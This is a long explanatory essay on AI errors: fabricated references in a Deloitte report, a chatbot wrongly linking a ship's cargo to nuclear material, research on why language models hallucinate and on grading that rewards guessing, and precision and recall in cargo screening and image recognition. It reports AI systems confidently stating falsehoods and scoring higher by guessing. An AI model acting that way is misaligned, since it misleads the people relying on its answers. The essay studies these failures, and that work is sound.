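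An outsider can find false citations and quotations without any logs. Storyboard18's *Deloitte's AI fiasco* recounts that Deloitte's report attributed some studies to the University of Sydney and Lund University in Sweden, though neither had published them. Searching library catalogues or emailing the supposed author is usually enough to expose such a citation. Checking a court quotation takes a little more work, because the checker has to look for the words in the judgment.

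According to *Deloitte will refund Australian government for AI hallucination-filled report*, the report attached its invented quotation to a real ruling by Justice Jennifer Davies and misspelled her name as "Davis". Anyone who checked only that the case existed would have missed the invented quotation. The misspelling is also an error, but a person could easily have made it while typing, so it is weak evidence that AI was used.

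How the invented material got into the report is less clear. The revised version discloses that "a generative AI large language model (Azure OpenAI GPT-4o) based tool chain" was used to help assess whether the state of a system's code could be mapped to business requirements and compliance needs, a very different task from writing a reference list. Storyboard18 reports that Deloitte admitted to a broader use, helping to draft parts of the report, which would explain the citations much better. Language models often fabricate citations, but that does not prove that one fabricated these, so the Associated Press story in Newsday (2025) is right to refer to "apparent AI-generated errors". The drafts would show when each reference first appeared, and their editing history might show whether a person or a program added it.

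Nobody removed the false references before publication. That is a separate fault from inventing them, and it would remain even if the drafts showed that a consultant had invented every one.

Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The revised version keeps only 127 of the original 141 sources, and TechRadar's *Deloitte forced to refund Aussie government after admitting it used AI* reports that more than a dozen of the deleted references were false. According to Fortune (2025), the firm maintained that the updates did not affect the report's "substantive content, findings, and recommendations".

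This may be true, but it is not very reassuring, because if fourteen sources can be removed without changing a finding, the findings probably never depended on them. Rudge had made much the same complaint when he said that the report used his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy", cited without being read. He also objected that the false quotation misrepresented the law to the government, which is a substantive error.

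### Why one event can have several faults

A false statement usually does harm only after one person or system introduces it and several others fail to catch it. For each fault, an investigator can ask whether the harm would still have happened without it. In Minab, a correct database entry would probably have prevented the strike, since military experts told Albergotti that a target identified as a school would have come off the list. A working connection between the analyst's tool and the database, a warning from Maven, or a careful comparison of old and new pictures might also have prevented it. Each of these failures was therefore arguably a cause of the strike, but not the only one.

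A single label names one fault and leaves out the others. Someone who reads only that the Pentagon blames AI will probably ask what was wrong with Maven, and won't ask why a note from 2019 never reached the target database. "Human error" has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out the staff's mistaken belief about what the software would check. Calling the Deloitte references hallucinations may well be correct, but it draws attention to GPT-4o and away from the people who published the references without opening the sources.

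### What the public facts leave open in the ship case

In the ship case, most of the seven questions have no public answer because the manifest, the prompt and the chatbot's first answer are unpublished. Raw Story quotes CNN as saying that the signals intelligence the chatbot used was "in government holdings". If the chatbot searched those holdings itself, it had many chances to pick up the wrong record. Without seeing what the chatbot received, outsiders cannot tell whether it "made up a conclusion", as The Maritime Executive writes, or drew a bad inference. The same article reports a claim by CNN's sources that similar errors had happened before. Records of those cases could be useful, especially if they involved the same tool.

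The public facts are compatible with all of these explanations, alone or in combination:

- The intelligence about the cargo was wrong or out of date before the analyst used the chatbot.
- The chatbot received the record of another ship or another voyage, or only part of the right record.
- It misread a description of the cargo, perhaps an abbreviation or a poor translation.
- It read each source correctly but combined them into a conclusion that they did not support.
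- It invented a nuclear link that had no basis in anything it received.
- The analyst's question assumed that the cargo was suspicious, and the chatbot went along with it.
- The chatbot's answer was cautious, and the analyst or the second use of AI made it sound certain.

An overstatement by the analyst is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because officials found that the chatbot itself had identified the material wrongly.

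## Why language models state falsehoods, and how to test a wrong answer

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucinations are a special case of error and don't need a separate explanation. They explain them with the same statistics that explain why a classifier mislabels pictures. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with a question about the birthday of its first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. The language model DeepSeek-V3 was told to give the date only if it knew it. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn.

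### From judging statements to writing them

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a huge collection of documents. In post-training, developers adjust it to be more useful and, often, to give fewer false answers. Kalai and colleagues show that a model will produce some falsehoods after pretraining even if the documents contain none.

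The proof compares writing a statement with the apparently easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. In an imaginary test, half the items are true statements from the same source as the training text, and the other half are falsehoods picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test. If the model gives a statement a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible falsehoods, the statement counts as "valid", and otherwise as "invalid". Kalai and colleagues prove that

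$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test items it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). $|V|$ is the number of valid statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which is how far the model's probabilities are from real frequencies. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains about 70 percent of the time.

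A birthday shows how the formula works. Suppose a model has learned nothing about when someone was born and gives each of 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. There are 364 false dates, so the cut-off is 1/364. Every date falls below it, so the classifier marks them all "invalid". It is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half of the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is one half. With one valid date and $\delta$ equal to zero, the formula gives a lower bound of 363/364 on the share of the model's birthdays that are false. The actual share is 364/365, so the bound is almost exact.

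The factor of two arises because falsehoods make up only half of the test. A falsehood that the model rates too highly therefore counts for $1/(2|E|)$ in the test, but the model writes it with a probability above $1/|E|$, which is more than twice as much. True statements that the model rates too low lead to falsehoods indirectly, because the missing probability has to go to other statements. If there are few true statements and many plausible false ones, most of it goes to the false ones.

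The bound applies to calibrated models, which pretraining tends to produce. If scaling some of a model's probabilities up or down would make it fit its training text better, further training will usually make that adjustment, which brings $\delta$ close to zero. Post-training can make calibration worse. Kalai and colleagues reprint an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before one kind of post-training and noticeably less so afterwards.

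For that reason they reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A program that answers using a database and a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know", would never hallucinate. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* claims to show that hallucinations are inevitable, but its formal definition counts any response outside a set of acceptable answers as a hallucination. Under that definition, "I don't know" is a hallucination unless the set includes it, so at least part of this dispute is about the definition.

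The theory also depends on what it counts as a fact. It grew out of earlier work by Kalai and Vempala. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this earlier work defines a fact as anything the source of the training documents can contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement was true. The 2025 paper explicitly separates valid statements from errors, but its bound still concerns what a model can learn from training text. A ship's current cargo is unlikely to be in that text, so an accurate answer has to come from documents that someone supplies.

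### Facts that appear only once

Language models learn things that follow a pattern much more easily than things that don't. Pretrained models rarely make spelling mistakes, because spelling patterns recur millions of times. But a model that hasn't seen a particular person's birthday can't work it out from other people's.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens from the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. They use Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If a fifth of the birds a birdwatcher records belong to species seen only once, the next bird has about a one-in-five chance of belonging to a new species. By the same reasoning, if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should give false answers to at least about 20 percent of birthday questions. The false answers need not be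 about the people whose birthdays appeared once, because those birthdays are used to estimate how many were never seen.

The full bound, which holds with at least 99 percent probability, subtracts a few corrections:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

Here sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, $N$ is the number of examples, and $\min_c|E_c|$ is the smallest number of false answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the simple rule's 20 percent becomes about 18 percent. With one million, it falls below 8 percent, so the simple rule is reliable only for very large collections.

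The rule explains why models rarely get national capitals wrong, since those appear often in training data. It does not explain fabricated references, like those in the Deloitte report. Authors, publishers and libraries list the same publication in many places, so few should appear only once, yet false references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) concede this in the journal version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They suggest that the model may be poorly suited to the task, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

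A poor fit between model and task can also cause errors about text the user has supplied. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 in ten separate trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three. The correct answer is one. Language models process text as tokens, here "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than as single letters. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the word out letter by letter before answering and got it right. This error resembles a chatbot misreading a manifest more closely than the birthday error does, because the chatbot also had the information it needed.

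Kalai and colleagues list other causes that also produce errors in ordinary classifiers, including questions unlike anything in the training data, problems too hard for any computer to solve quickly, and false statements in the training text. Their mathematics supports the view that a hallucination and a misidentification can have the same statistical origin, but it can't be used to tell which cause produced a particular false sentence.

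### Why grading rewards guessing

The pretraining theory explains why models make errors, but not why they state them so confidently. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the paper, includes confidence in its definition of hallucination. The paper attributes this confidence to the way developers test their models.

Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a test-taker who is unsure does best by guessing. Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. One declines the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets four right and scores 64, but also states 36 falsehoods. Developers who choose models by score will choose the second.

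This kind of grading is common. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit. The 2026 version of their paper adds an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

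Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. They choose a confidence threshold $t$, award one point for a correct answer and zero for "I don't know", and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Answering beats declining when this expected score is above zero. Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. The model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

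For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is $0.75/0.25$, or 3 points. An answer with an 80 percent chance of being right scores $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points on average, so answering raises the expected score. At 75 percent the average is zero, and at 60 percent it is $-0.6$. In the example of 100 questions, the cautious model still scores 60, while the guesser falls to $64 - 36 \times 3 = -44$. The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile above 67 percent. The 2026 version has the correct figure.

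The rule works only if the model's confidence matches its chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues tried it on four leading models of late 2025, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tested a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which a model answers twice, compares the answers and declines to answer if they disagree. The table shows the results when the questions did not mention a penalty. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores and may be off by about a point because of rounding.

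| Model | Correct, one answer | Correct, with comparison | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The comparison removed between a third and about two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also removed some correct answers from every model. On a leaderboard that counts only correct answers, the safer version would have scored lower in all four cases. When the questions stated how answers would be scored, the safer version did better at every penalty. When the rules gave no reward for declining, the model picked the better of its two answers instead, so being cautious did not lower its score.

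The same trial showed a good deal of overconfidence. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the comparison, even though the questions stated the penalty. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. Telling a chatbot to answer only when it is 75 percent sure therefore does not guarantee that it will.

The trial supports the claim that ordinary scores discourage a useful safeguard, but it doesn't show how many of today's hallucinations are caused by leaderboards. Measuring that would require training similar models under different scoring rules and comparing how often they state falsehoods. The researchers also acknowledge that users rarely specify a confidence threshold when they ask a question.

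Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* argues that users accustomed to confident answers would quickly leave if ChatGPT answered "I don't know" to even 30 percent of questions. The 30 percent is the writer's estimate, not a measurement. This commercial objection is plausible for a general chatbot, but it has less force for an intelligence analyst, who loses little when a model says "I don't know" and could cause great harm by relying on a confident falsehood. Kalai and colleagues themselves note that how serious an error is depends on how the answer is used, and that a made-up acronym matters less than a false capacity limit for a lift.

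### When the model has the fact and still gets it wrong

A model may also answer a question it should decline because something in the question looks familiar. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers studied features inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers found that some features promote declining and are active by default when a user asks a question. When the question contains a well-known name, other features suppress these default features and the model answers.

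The model correctly answered a question about which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer when the researchers substituted an invented name, Michael Batkin. When the researchers activated the model's features for known answers, it gave a false answer about Batkin. They think some natural hallucinations arise in much the same way. For example, the model recognized the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, but when asked for one of his papers, it named a famous one that he did not write. This is good evidence of a mechanism in one model on a handful of questions, but that mechanism may not account for most false answers.

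Other false answers concern facts that the model has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) analysed four million responses from 13 language models to separate facts a model lacked from facts it had stored but failed to recall. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts in the test, so many of their errors were failures of recall. When models worked through intermediate steps before answering, they recalled a substantial share of the stored facts they had otherwise missed.

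A wrong answer from a current model is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the fact. This is consistent with the theory about facts seen once, which concerns pretrained models and arbitrary details. The figures might be much lower for obscure details, such as a date that appeared in one local obituary.

A model can also recall the relevant facts and then choose the wrong one of two candidates, an error close to misidentification. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that could fit either of two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled one out, and asked the model to choose the scientist who matched the whole description. They also asked about the deciding facts separately to check whether the model knew them.

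Across 2,925 questions and eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, the error rate ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 percent when the only options were the two names. Many errors remained even when the model had answered the separate questions correctly, because it also had to use those facts to compare the candidates.

The researchers explain this as a contest between the evidence in the question and associations from training. In one of their examples, a model must choose between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi as the physicist who did not formulate special relativity. The word "not" rules out Einstein, but so many texts link him to relativity that a model may choose him anyway. In another, a user wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The user needs to drive because the car has to be there, but many models recommend walking, presumably because people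 usually walk short distances.

Hu and colleagues tested language models on 500 everyday choices of this second kind. Gemini got 3.6 percent wrong, GPT 8.8 percent, Claude 16.2 percent and DeepSeek 36.4 percent. The large differences suggest that developers can greatly reduce such errors.

Their mathematical account is less convincing than the experiment. They assume that the rest of the question does not change the two candidates' relative plausibility to the model, which almost guarantees that the more common association wins. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail if the two candidates often appeared together in the model's training data, and that the model may then avoid the error.

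The same problem could arise with a cargo manifest that lists "tubes for centrifugal pumps". If the supplied intelligence also mentions enrichment, a model might report the tubes as "centrifuge parts" because "enrichment" and "centrifuge" often appear together in its training text. It might make this error even though it would correctly explain the difference between a pump and a gas centrifuge if asked. This is only an analogy, because Hu and colleagues did not test cargo documents.

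### Rewording the question

An outsider usually can't see a model's features or training data, but can ask it the same question in other words. Kim and colleagues turned this into a test. It works as follows:

1. Start with a question that the model has answered wrongly and for which the right answer is known.
2. Write about ten new versions that ask for the same thing without adding hints.
3. Put them all to the same model, with little or no randomness in how it picks words.
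4. Mark each response as correct, incorrect or uncertain.

If any version produces the right answer, the original error is a "semantic illusion". If none does, the error is a "confabulation" when the model never expresses uncertainty, and "expressed uncertainty" when it does so at least once. Kim and colleagues don't count "expressed uncertainty" as hallucination.

In an invented example, a port opened in 1987, but a chatbot says 1978 when a user asks, "What year did the port open?" "When did the port begin operating?" would be a fair rewording if the port began operating as soon as it opened. "Did the port open in the late 1980s?" would not be fair, because it hints at the answer. The table shows how the chatbot's answers to ten fair rewordings would determine the label.

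| Responses to the ten new versions | Label |
|---|---|
| One gives 1987 and nine give wrong years | Semantic illusion |
| All ten flatly state wrong years | Confabulation |
| Nine give wrong years and one is "I don't know" | Expressed uncertainty |
| One gives 1987 and nine are "I don't know" | Semantic illusion |

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When researchers ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two" because the wording misleads them, even though they know the story is about Noah. "Confabulation" is a clinical term for false accounts that fill gaps in memory.

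In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use "confabulation" differently, to mean an output that is wrong and arbitrary. They look for such outputs by measuring how much the meaning varies across a model's answers to the same question. An error that disappears in one of ten rewordings of a question might be a confabulation by their definition but a semantic illusion by Kim and colleagues' definition. DeepSeek's three different birthdays look like confabulation as Farquhar and colleagues define it, and would also meet Kim and colleagues' definition if ten rewordings produced only more wrong dates.

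The labels in the 2026 test apply to the question as a whole, not to the answer the user saw. In the third row of the table, the chatbot told the user flatly that the port opened in 1978, but the case doesn't count as a hallucination because the chatbot answered "I don't know" to another version of the question. If the chatbot first answers "I don't know" and later gives the right year, the case counts as a semantic illusion under the formal rule, even though the chatbot never stated a falsehood. Anyone writing about an incident should therefore report the original answer and the test result separately.

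Using ten versions of each question is a compromise. Kim and colleagues wrote 30 versions of each and compared the labels from smaller sets with those from the full set. With about ten versions, agreement reached roughly 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They also checked that the new wordings had not added information that made the correct answer much more likely.

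Testing more versions can still change the result. For a typical semantic illusion, only 17 percent of the 30 versions produced the right answer in one model and 13 percent in the other. If each version is treated as an independent try, a test of ten versions would produce no right answers about 16 to 25 percent of the time. "Confabulation" therefore means only that nobody has yet found a wording that works, and the model may still have the fact. Kim and colleagues make the same point when they call their confabulation rate an upper limit on inaccessible knowledge.

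### What the test revealed about existing methods

Researchers rarely make these distinctions. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. In 35 percent of them, an error had to be confident or plausible to count as a hallucination, while 40 percent counted any factual error. They also surveyed 24 first authors on such papers, and 23 thought that researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. The survey is small, but a gap this wide is hard to dismiss. Because definitions differ, two published hallucination rates may not be comparable, even for the same model.

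About 15 percent of the audited papers concluded that a model needed outside knowledge to correct its errors. Most of them did not test whether a different wording, instruction or setting would have been enough.

The team then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using short factual questions from SimpleQA and the trivia collection TriviaQA. The methods received only the original wording of each question. When the instructions asked for only an answer, 62 percent of the errors were semantic illusions, 36 percent were confabulations and 2 percent were expressed uncertainty. When the team added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, confabulations fell to 4 percent and expressed uncertainty rose to 32 percent, while semantic illusions barely changed, at 64 percent.

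That impressive fall shows that an invitation could get the model to admit uncertainty at least once on most of these questions. The researchers added the invitation to the set of test conditions, where a single "I don't know" is enough to change the label, so the model may still give false answers to the original wording.

Seven of the methods detect hallucinations from signs of uncertainty, such as hedging words, inconsistent answers or patterns inside the model. The table gives their average results.

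| Type of error | Detected errors corrected, answer-only instructions | Detected errors corrected, with "I don't know" invited |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 29.5% | 30.4% |
| Confabulation | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 0.0% | 0.4% |

These methods were therefore many times better at correcting semantic illusions than confabulations. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected more confabulations, but still only about 20 percent, and they too were better at correcting semantic illusions. Extra information helps only if it includes the missing fact.

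The detection results were less clear. With answer-only instructions, the seven methods missed about the same share of confabulations (34 percent) as of semantic illusions (36 percent). After the invitation had moved most confabulations into another category, the methods missed, on average, half of those that remained. But results varied widely between methods, so that average is a poor guide to how any particular detector performs.

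Kim and colleagues also criticise the detectors for giving their highest hallucination scores to expressed uncertainty. This criticism is fair when the model has already warned the user. But most cases with this label after the invitation had been confabulations before it, meaning the model had answered the original question with a flatly stated falsehood. Users would want a detector to flag such an answer.

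The correction results could look circular, since a confabulation is by definition an error that rewording has failed to fix. The paper's response is that the correction methods never saw the reworded questions, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't use rewording. This only partly answers the objection, because a question that a model has got wrong in every version is probably just harder for it than one it sometimes gets right, and most methods would do worse on harder questions. The trial shows that the labels help predict which errors can be corrected, but it is weaker evidence that there are two different kinds of error.

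The evidence also comes from a narrow setting. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B are small open-weight models, far less capable than the leading systems of late 2026. The team checked on three other models that about ten versions are enough, but did not repeat the full trial of 14 methods on them. All the questions had short, checkable answers, and the models had to answer without consulting any documents.

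One could adapt the test for an analyst with a manifest by giving the model the same documents each time and rewording only the question. If one version produced "pumps" and the others "centrifuge parts", the documents would evidently contain enough for a correct answer, and the investigator could examine how the wording affected the result. If every version produced "centrifuge parts", the cause might be a wrong document, a misreading or an unsupported conclusion. Kim and colleagues have not tested this use, so nobody knows whether ten versions would be enough for long or conflicting documents. Outsiders could not run the test for the Chinese ship, because it requires the right answer and the cargo is not public.

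## Measuring misidentification in cargo screening and image recognition

When a system chooses among fixed categories, engineers measure how often it goes wrong by counting each kind of right and wrong identification. They can do this across millions of cases, while rewording a question can only help explain one wrong answer at a time. The terms for these counts are older than chatbots, and engineers can use them without deciding what qualifies as a hallucination.

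### Four outcomes and the ratios built on them

Suppose a shipping line wants to find dangerous goods that shippers have declared as something else. A program gives every booking a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more suspicious bookings. It raises an alarm when the score reaches the decision threshold, a limit the engineers have chosen. Every booking then has one of four outcomes.

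| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous goods declared as something else | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Correctly declared cargo | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

"Positive" means only that the program reported the thing it was looking for. Engineers use the four counts to calculate three ratios:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

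Recall is the share of misdeclared bookings that the program catches. Precision is the share of its alarms that are right. The false alarm rate, also known as the false positive rate, is the share of correctly declared bookings that set off an alarm. A program with a false alarm rate of 2 percent may have a precision far below 98 percent, though a buyer may assume that 98 percent of its alarms are right.

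With more than two categories, engineers calculate the ratios separately for each label. If a classifier labels a crate of water pipe "weapons component", the error is a false positive for "weapons component" and a false negative for "pipe". If a report calls this "a false negative" without naming the label, readers could think the classifier missed a weapon.

### How shipping lines look for misdeclared cargo

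Shipping lines open few of the containers they carry, so they depend heavily on what shippers declare. Some shippers describe dangerous goods as harmless, by mistake or to avoid extra cost, and the crew may then stow them in an unsafe place. Misdeclared dangerous goods reportedly account for more than a quarter of all cargo-related incidents (Maritime Professional, *WSC Launches AI Tool for Detecting Misdeclared Goods*, 2025).

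On September 15, 2025, the World Shipping Council (2025), a trade association of container lines, announced a Cargo Safety Program to find such shipments before anyone loads them. According to PortNews, the software uses technology from the National Cargo Bureau, an inspection organisation, and reviews millions of bookings in real time by searching for keywords, looking for patterns in trade and applying AI algorithms. The shipping line assesses each alert and, when necessary, has the container inspected.

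A booking for "household goods", for example, might deserve an alert if the same company had previously shipped only fireworks. Customs authorities also X-ray some containers and can compare the declaration with an image of the contents. Machine learning was used to review cargo manifests before the council's programme began, and Allianz Commercial's *Extent of mis-declared cargo* (2020) noted that its use was growing.

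*AI Tool Launched to Detect Misdeclared and Dangerous Goods in Containers* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) reported that shipping lines with more than 70 percent of the world's container capacity had joined when the council launched the tool. This is an industry claim about membership and, like the millions of bookings, it doesn't show how much misdeclared cargo the tool finds or how many of its alerts are right. An outsider would need the tool's recall and precision to judge that, and those figures are hard to find.

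Even the shipping lines may not know the tool's recall. They inspect containers that set off alerts, so they learn which alerts were right. To learn what the tool missed, they would also have to open containers it passed as normal.

A shipper can make a false declaration about cargo, whether or not a program examines the declaration. The program can produce a false positive by wrongly flagging a correct declaration, or it can fail to detect a false one. "The cargo was misidentified" could describe any of these errors, so a report should specify who or what identified the cargo wrongly. In the Chinese ship case, a chatbot rather than a screening classifier misidentified the cargo.

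### One million bookings

In an invented example, a program screens one million bookings, of which 5,000 (0.5 percent) are misdeclared. It catches 90 percent of those and raises a false alarm for 2 percent of the rest.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdeclared | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Correctly declared | 19,900 | 975,100 | 995,000 |
| Total | 24,400 | 975,600 | 1,000,000 |

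Only 4,500 of the 24,400 alarms are right, so the precision is about 18 percent, and the remaining alarms concern shippers who declared their cargo correctly. The program is still useful, because a container with an alarm is about 37 times as likely to be misdeclared as one picked at random. But an alarm alone is poor evidence against any particular shipper.

Precision is low because correctly declared bookings outnumber the others by 199 to 1. A small percentage of a very large group can easily exceed a large percentage of a small one. If $b$ is the base rate (the share of all bookings that are misdeclared), $r$ the recall and $f$ the false alarm rate, then

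$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

The same program, with the same recall and false alarm rate, therefore has a very different precision when the base rate changes:

| Share of bookings misdeclared | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 450 | 19,990 | 2% |
| 0.5% | 4,500 | 19,900 | 18% |
| 5% | 45,000 | 19,000 | 70% |

Accuracy, the share of all bookings that the program classifies correctly, hides the problem. The program in the example is 98.0 percent accurate. A program that never raised an alarm would catch nothing but would be 99.5 percent accurate.

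The example also shows why missed cargo is hard to count. Among the 975,600 bookings without an alarm, 500 are misdeclared, or about one in 1,950. A shipping line that opened 10,000 of those containers at random would expect to find about five misdeclared ones, which is too few for a reliable estimate of recall.

A second check on the alarms greatly improves precision because 18 percent of the containers it covers are misdeclared, compared with 0.5 percent in the first check. If it also caught 90 percent of misdeclared containers and had a 2 percent false alarm rate, it would confirm 4,050 true alarms and only 398 false ones, for a precision of 91 percent, but the number of missed containers would rise from 500 to 950. This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. An employee who only rereads the same suspicious booking will probably repeat many of the program's errors,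 whereas one who opens the container probably won't.

The example assumes a base rate of 0.5 percent, and the published inspection figures are a poor substitute for that assumption. Schuler (2025), in *One in Ten Containers Fails Safety Check, WSC Warns*, reported that 11.39 percent of inspected shipments had deficiencies in 2024. That figure combines inspections in seven countries, according to ICHCA's *WSC report reveals 11.39% deficiency rate found by government cargo inspection programmes*. It includes wrong paperwork and bad packing as well as misdeclared goods. Using it as the base rate in the formula would raise the calculated precision from 18 percent to 85 percent.

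Applying the figure to uninspected containers is also risky. The Maritime Executive's *WSC Warns 11 Percent of Containers Have Safety Issues* gives an extrapolation to about 27.5 million of 250 million containers a year. This assumes that inspected containers are typical of the rest, but inspectors may well choose those that carry dangerous goods or look suspicious.

Results vary widely with the containers inspected. *US exporters more likely to misdeclare dangerous cargo says NCB*, in Container News, reports that the National Cargo Bureau made 32,387 inspections of dangerous-goods containers in the United States in one year and found 7.9 percent non-compliant. Among containers of dangerous goods leaving the country, the failure rate was 38 percent. About 6.5 percent of containers with dangerous goods had misdeclared cargo, which is closer to the figure required for the formula but does not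 cover ordinary bookings. The bureau's *NCB Container Inspections Safety Initiative* (2024) explains that it started a second round of inspections to determine how common the problem remained.

### Moving the threshold

Engineers can make the same program more or less cautious by changing its threshold. A lower threshold produces more alarms, both true and false. The next table uses the same one million bookings, 5,000 of them misdeclared, and adds invented results for two other thresholds.

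| Threshold | Recall | False alarm rate | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 6% | 4,900 | 100 | 59,700 | 8% |
| Middle | 90% | 2% | 4,500 | 500 | 19,900 | 18% |
| High | 70% | 0.3% | 3,500 | 1,500 | 2,985 | 54% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches another 1,000 misdeclared bookings and adds 16,915 false alarms, or about 17 for each extra catch. Lowering it from middle to low catches only 400 more and adds 39,800 false alarms, or about 100 for each extra catch. The ratio rises because the program must start flagging bookings that look almost normal.

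The right threshold depends on how much harm a missed container and a false alarm would each do. The table also shows how a seller could mislead a buyer without stating anything false. The seller could say that the program "catches 98 percent of misdeclared cargo", which is true at the low threshold, and that it has "only 0.3 percent false alarms", which is true at the high one, without mentioning that it can't achieve both at once.

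### Objects that are not in the picture

The word "hallucination" returns to image recognition with vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in text. Object hallucination usually means reporting an object that is absent. *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning* (2026) defines it more broadly, covering "non-existent objects or details". If a model calls a bicycle a motorcycle, engineers would usually call the error misclassification, because the object is there and only the name is wrong.

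Misclassification and object hallucination are hard to distinguish in practice. Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, describe object hallucination as an answer that "names an object the image does not contain". By that description, mistaking a bicycle for a motorcycle is also an object hallucination if the image contains no motorcycle. A common type of test uses questions such as "Is there a bottle in the image?" A model that mistakes a vase for a bottle will wrongly answer "yes", as will a model that reports a bottle on an empty table.

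Luo and colleagues tested whether models notice that something is missing. They edited photographs of ordinary objects to remove one essential part from each, such as the handlebar of a bicycle or the spout of a kettle. This produced 452 pairs of edited and original pictures. For each picture, they asked whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

Nine models released in 2026 answered correctly for 94 to nearly 100 percent of the original pictures but only 40 to 70 percent of the edited ones. All nine missed the same 73 removed parts. Three people who did not know which pictures had been edited answered correctly for 97.6 percent of the edited ones. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers re-edited any picture that at least two of the three got wrong, but the gap between the people and the models is too large for this to explain.

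If "part missing" is the positive result, a model's recall is the share of edited pictures it gets right, and its false alarm rate is the share of originals in which it wrongly reports a missing part. Half of the test pictures had a missing part, but in a factory the share might be nearer 1 percent. The last column below shows the precision at 1 percent, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision if 1% of objects lack the part |
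|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.1% | 2.9% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 54.2% | 1.5% | 26% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.9% | 0.2% | 68% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 39.6% | 3.8% | 10% |

Gemini finds the most missing parts, but four out of five of its alarms would be false. Most of GPT-6.1 Sol's alarms would be right, though it fails to detect more than half of the missing parts. Its lead in precision is uncertain because its false alarm rate is based on a single wrong answer among 452 originals. If the true rate were 1.2 percent, the upper end of the published margin of error, only about 28 percent of its alarms would be right.

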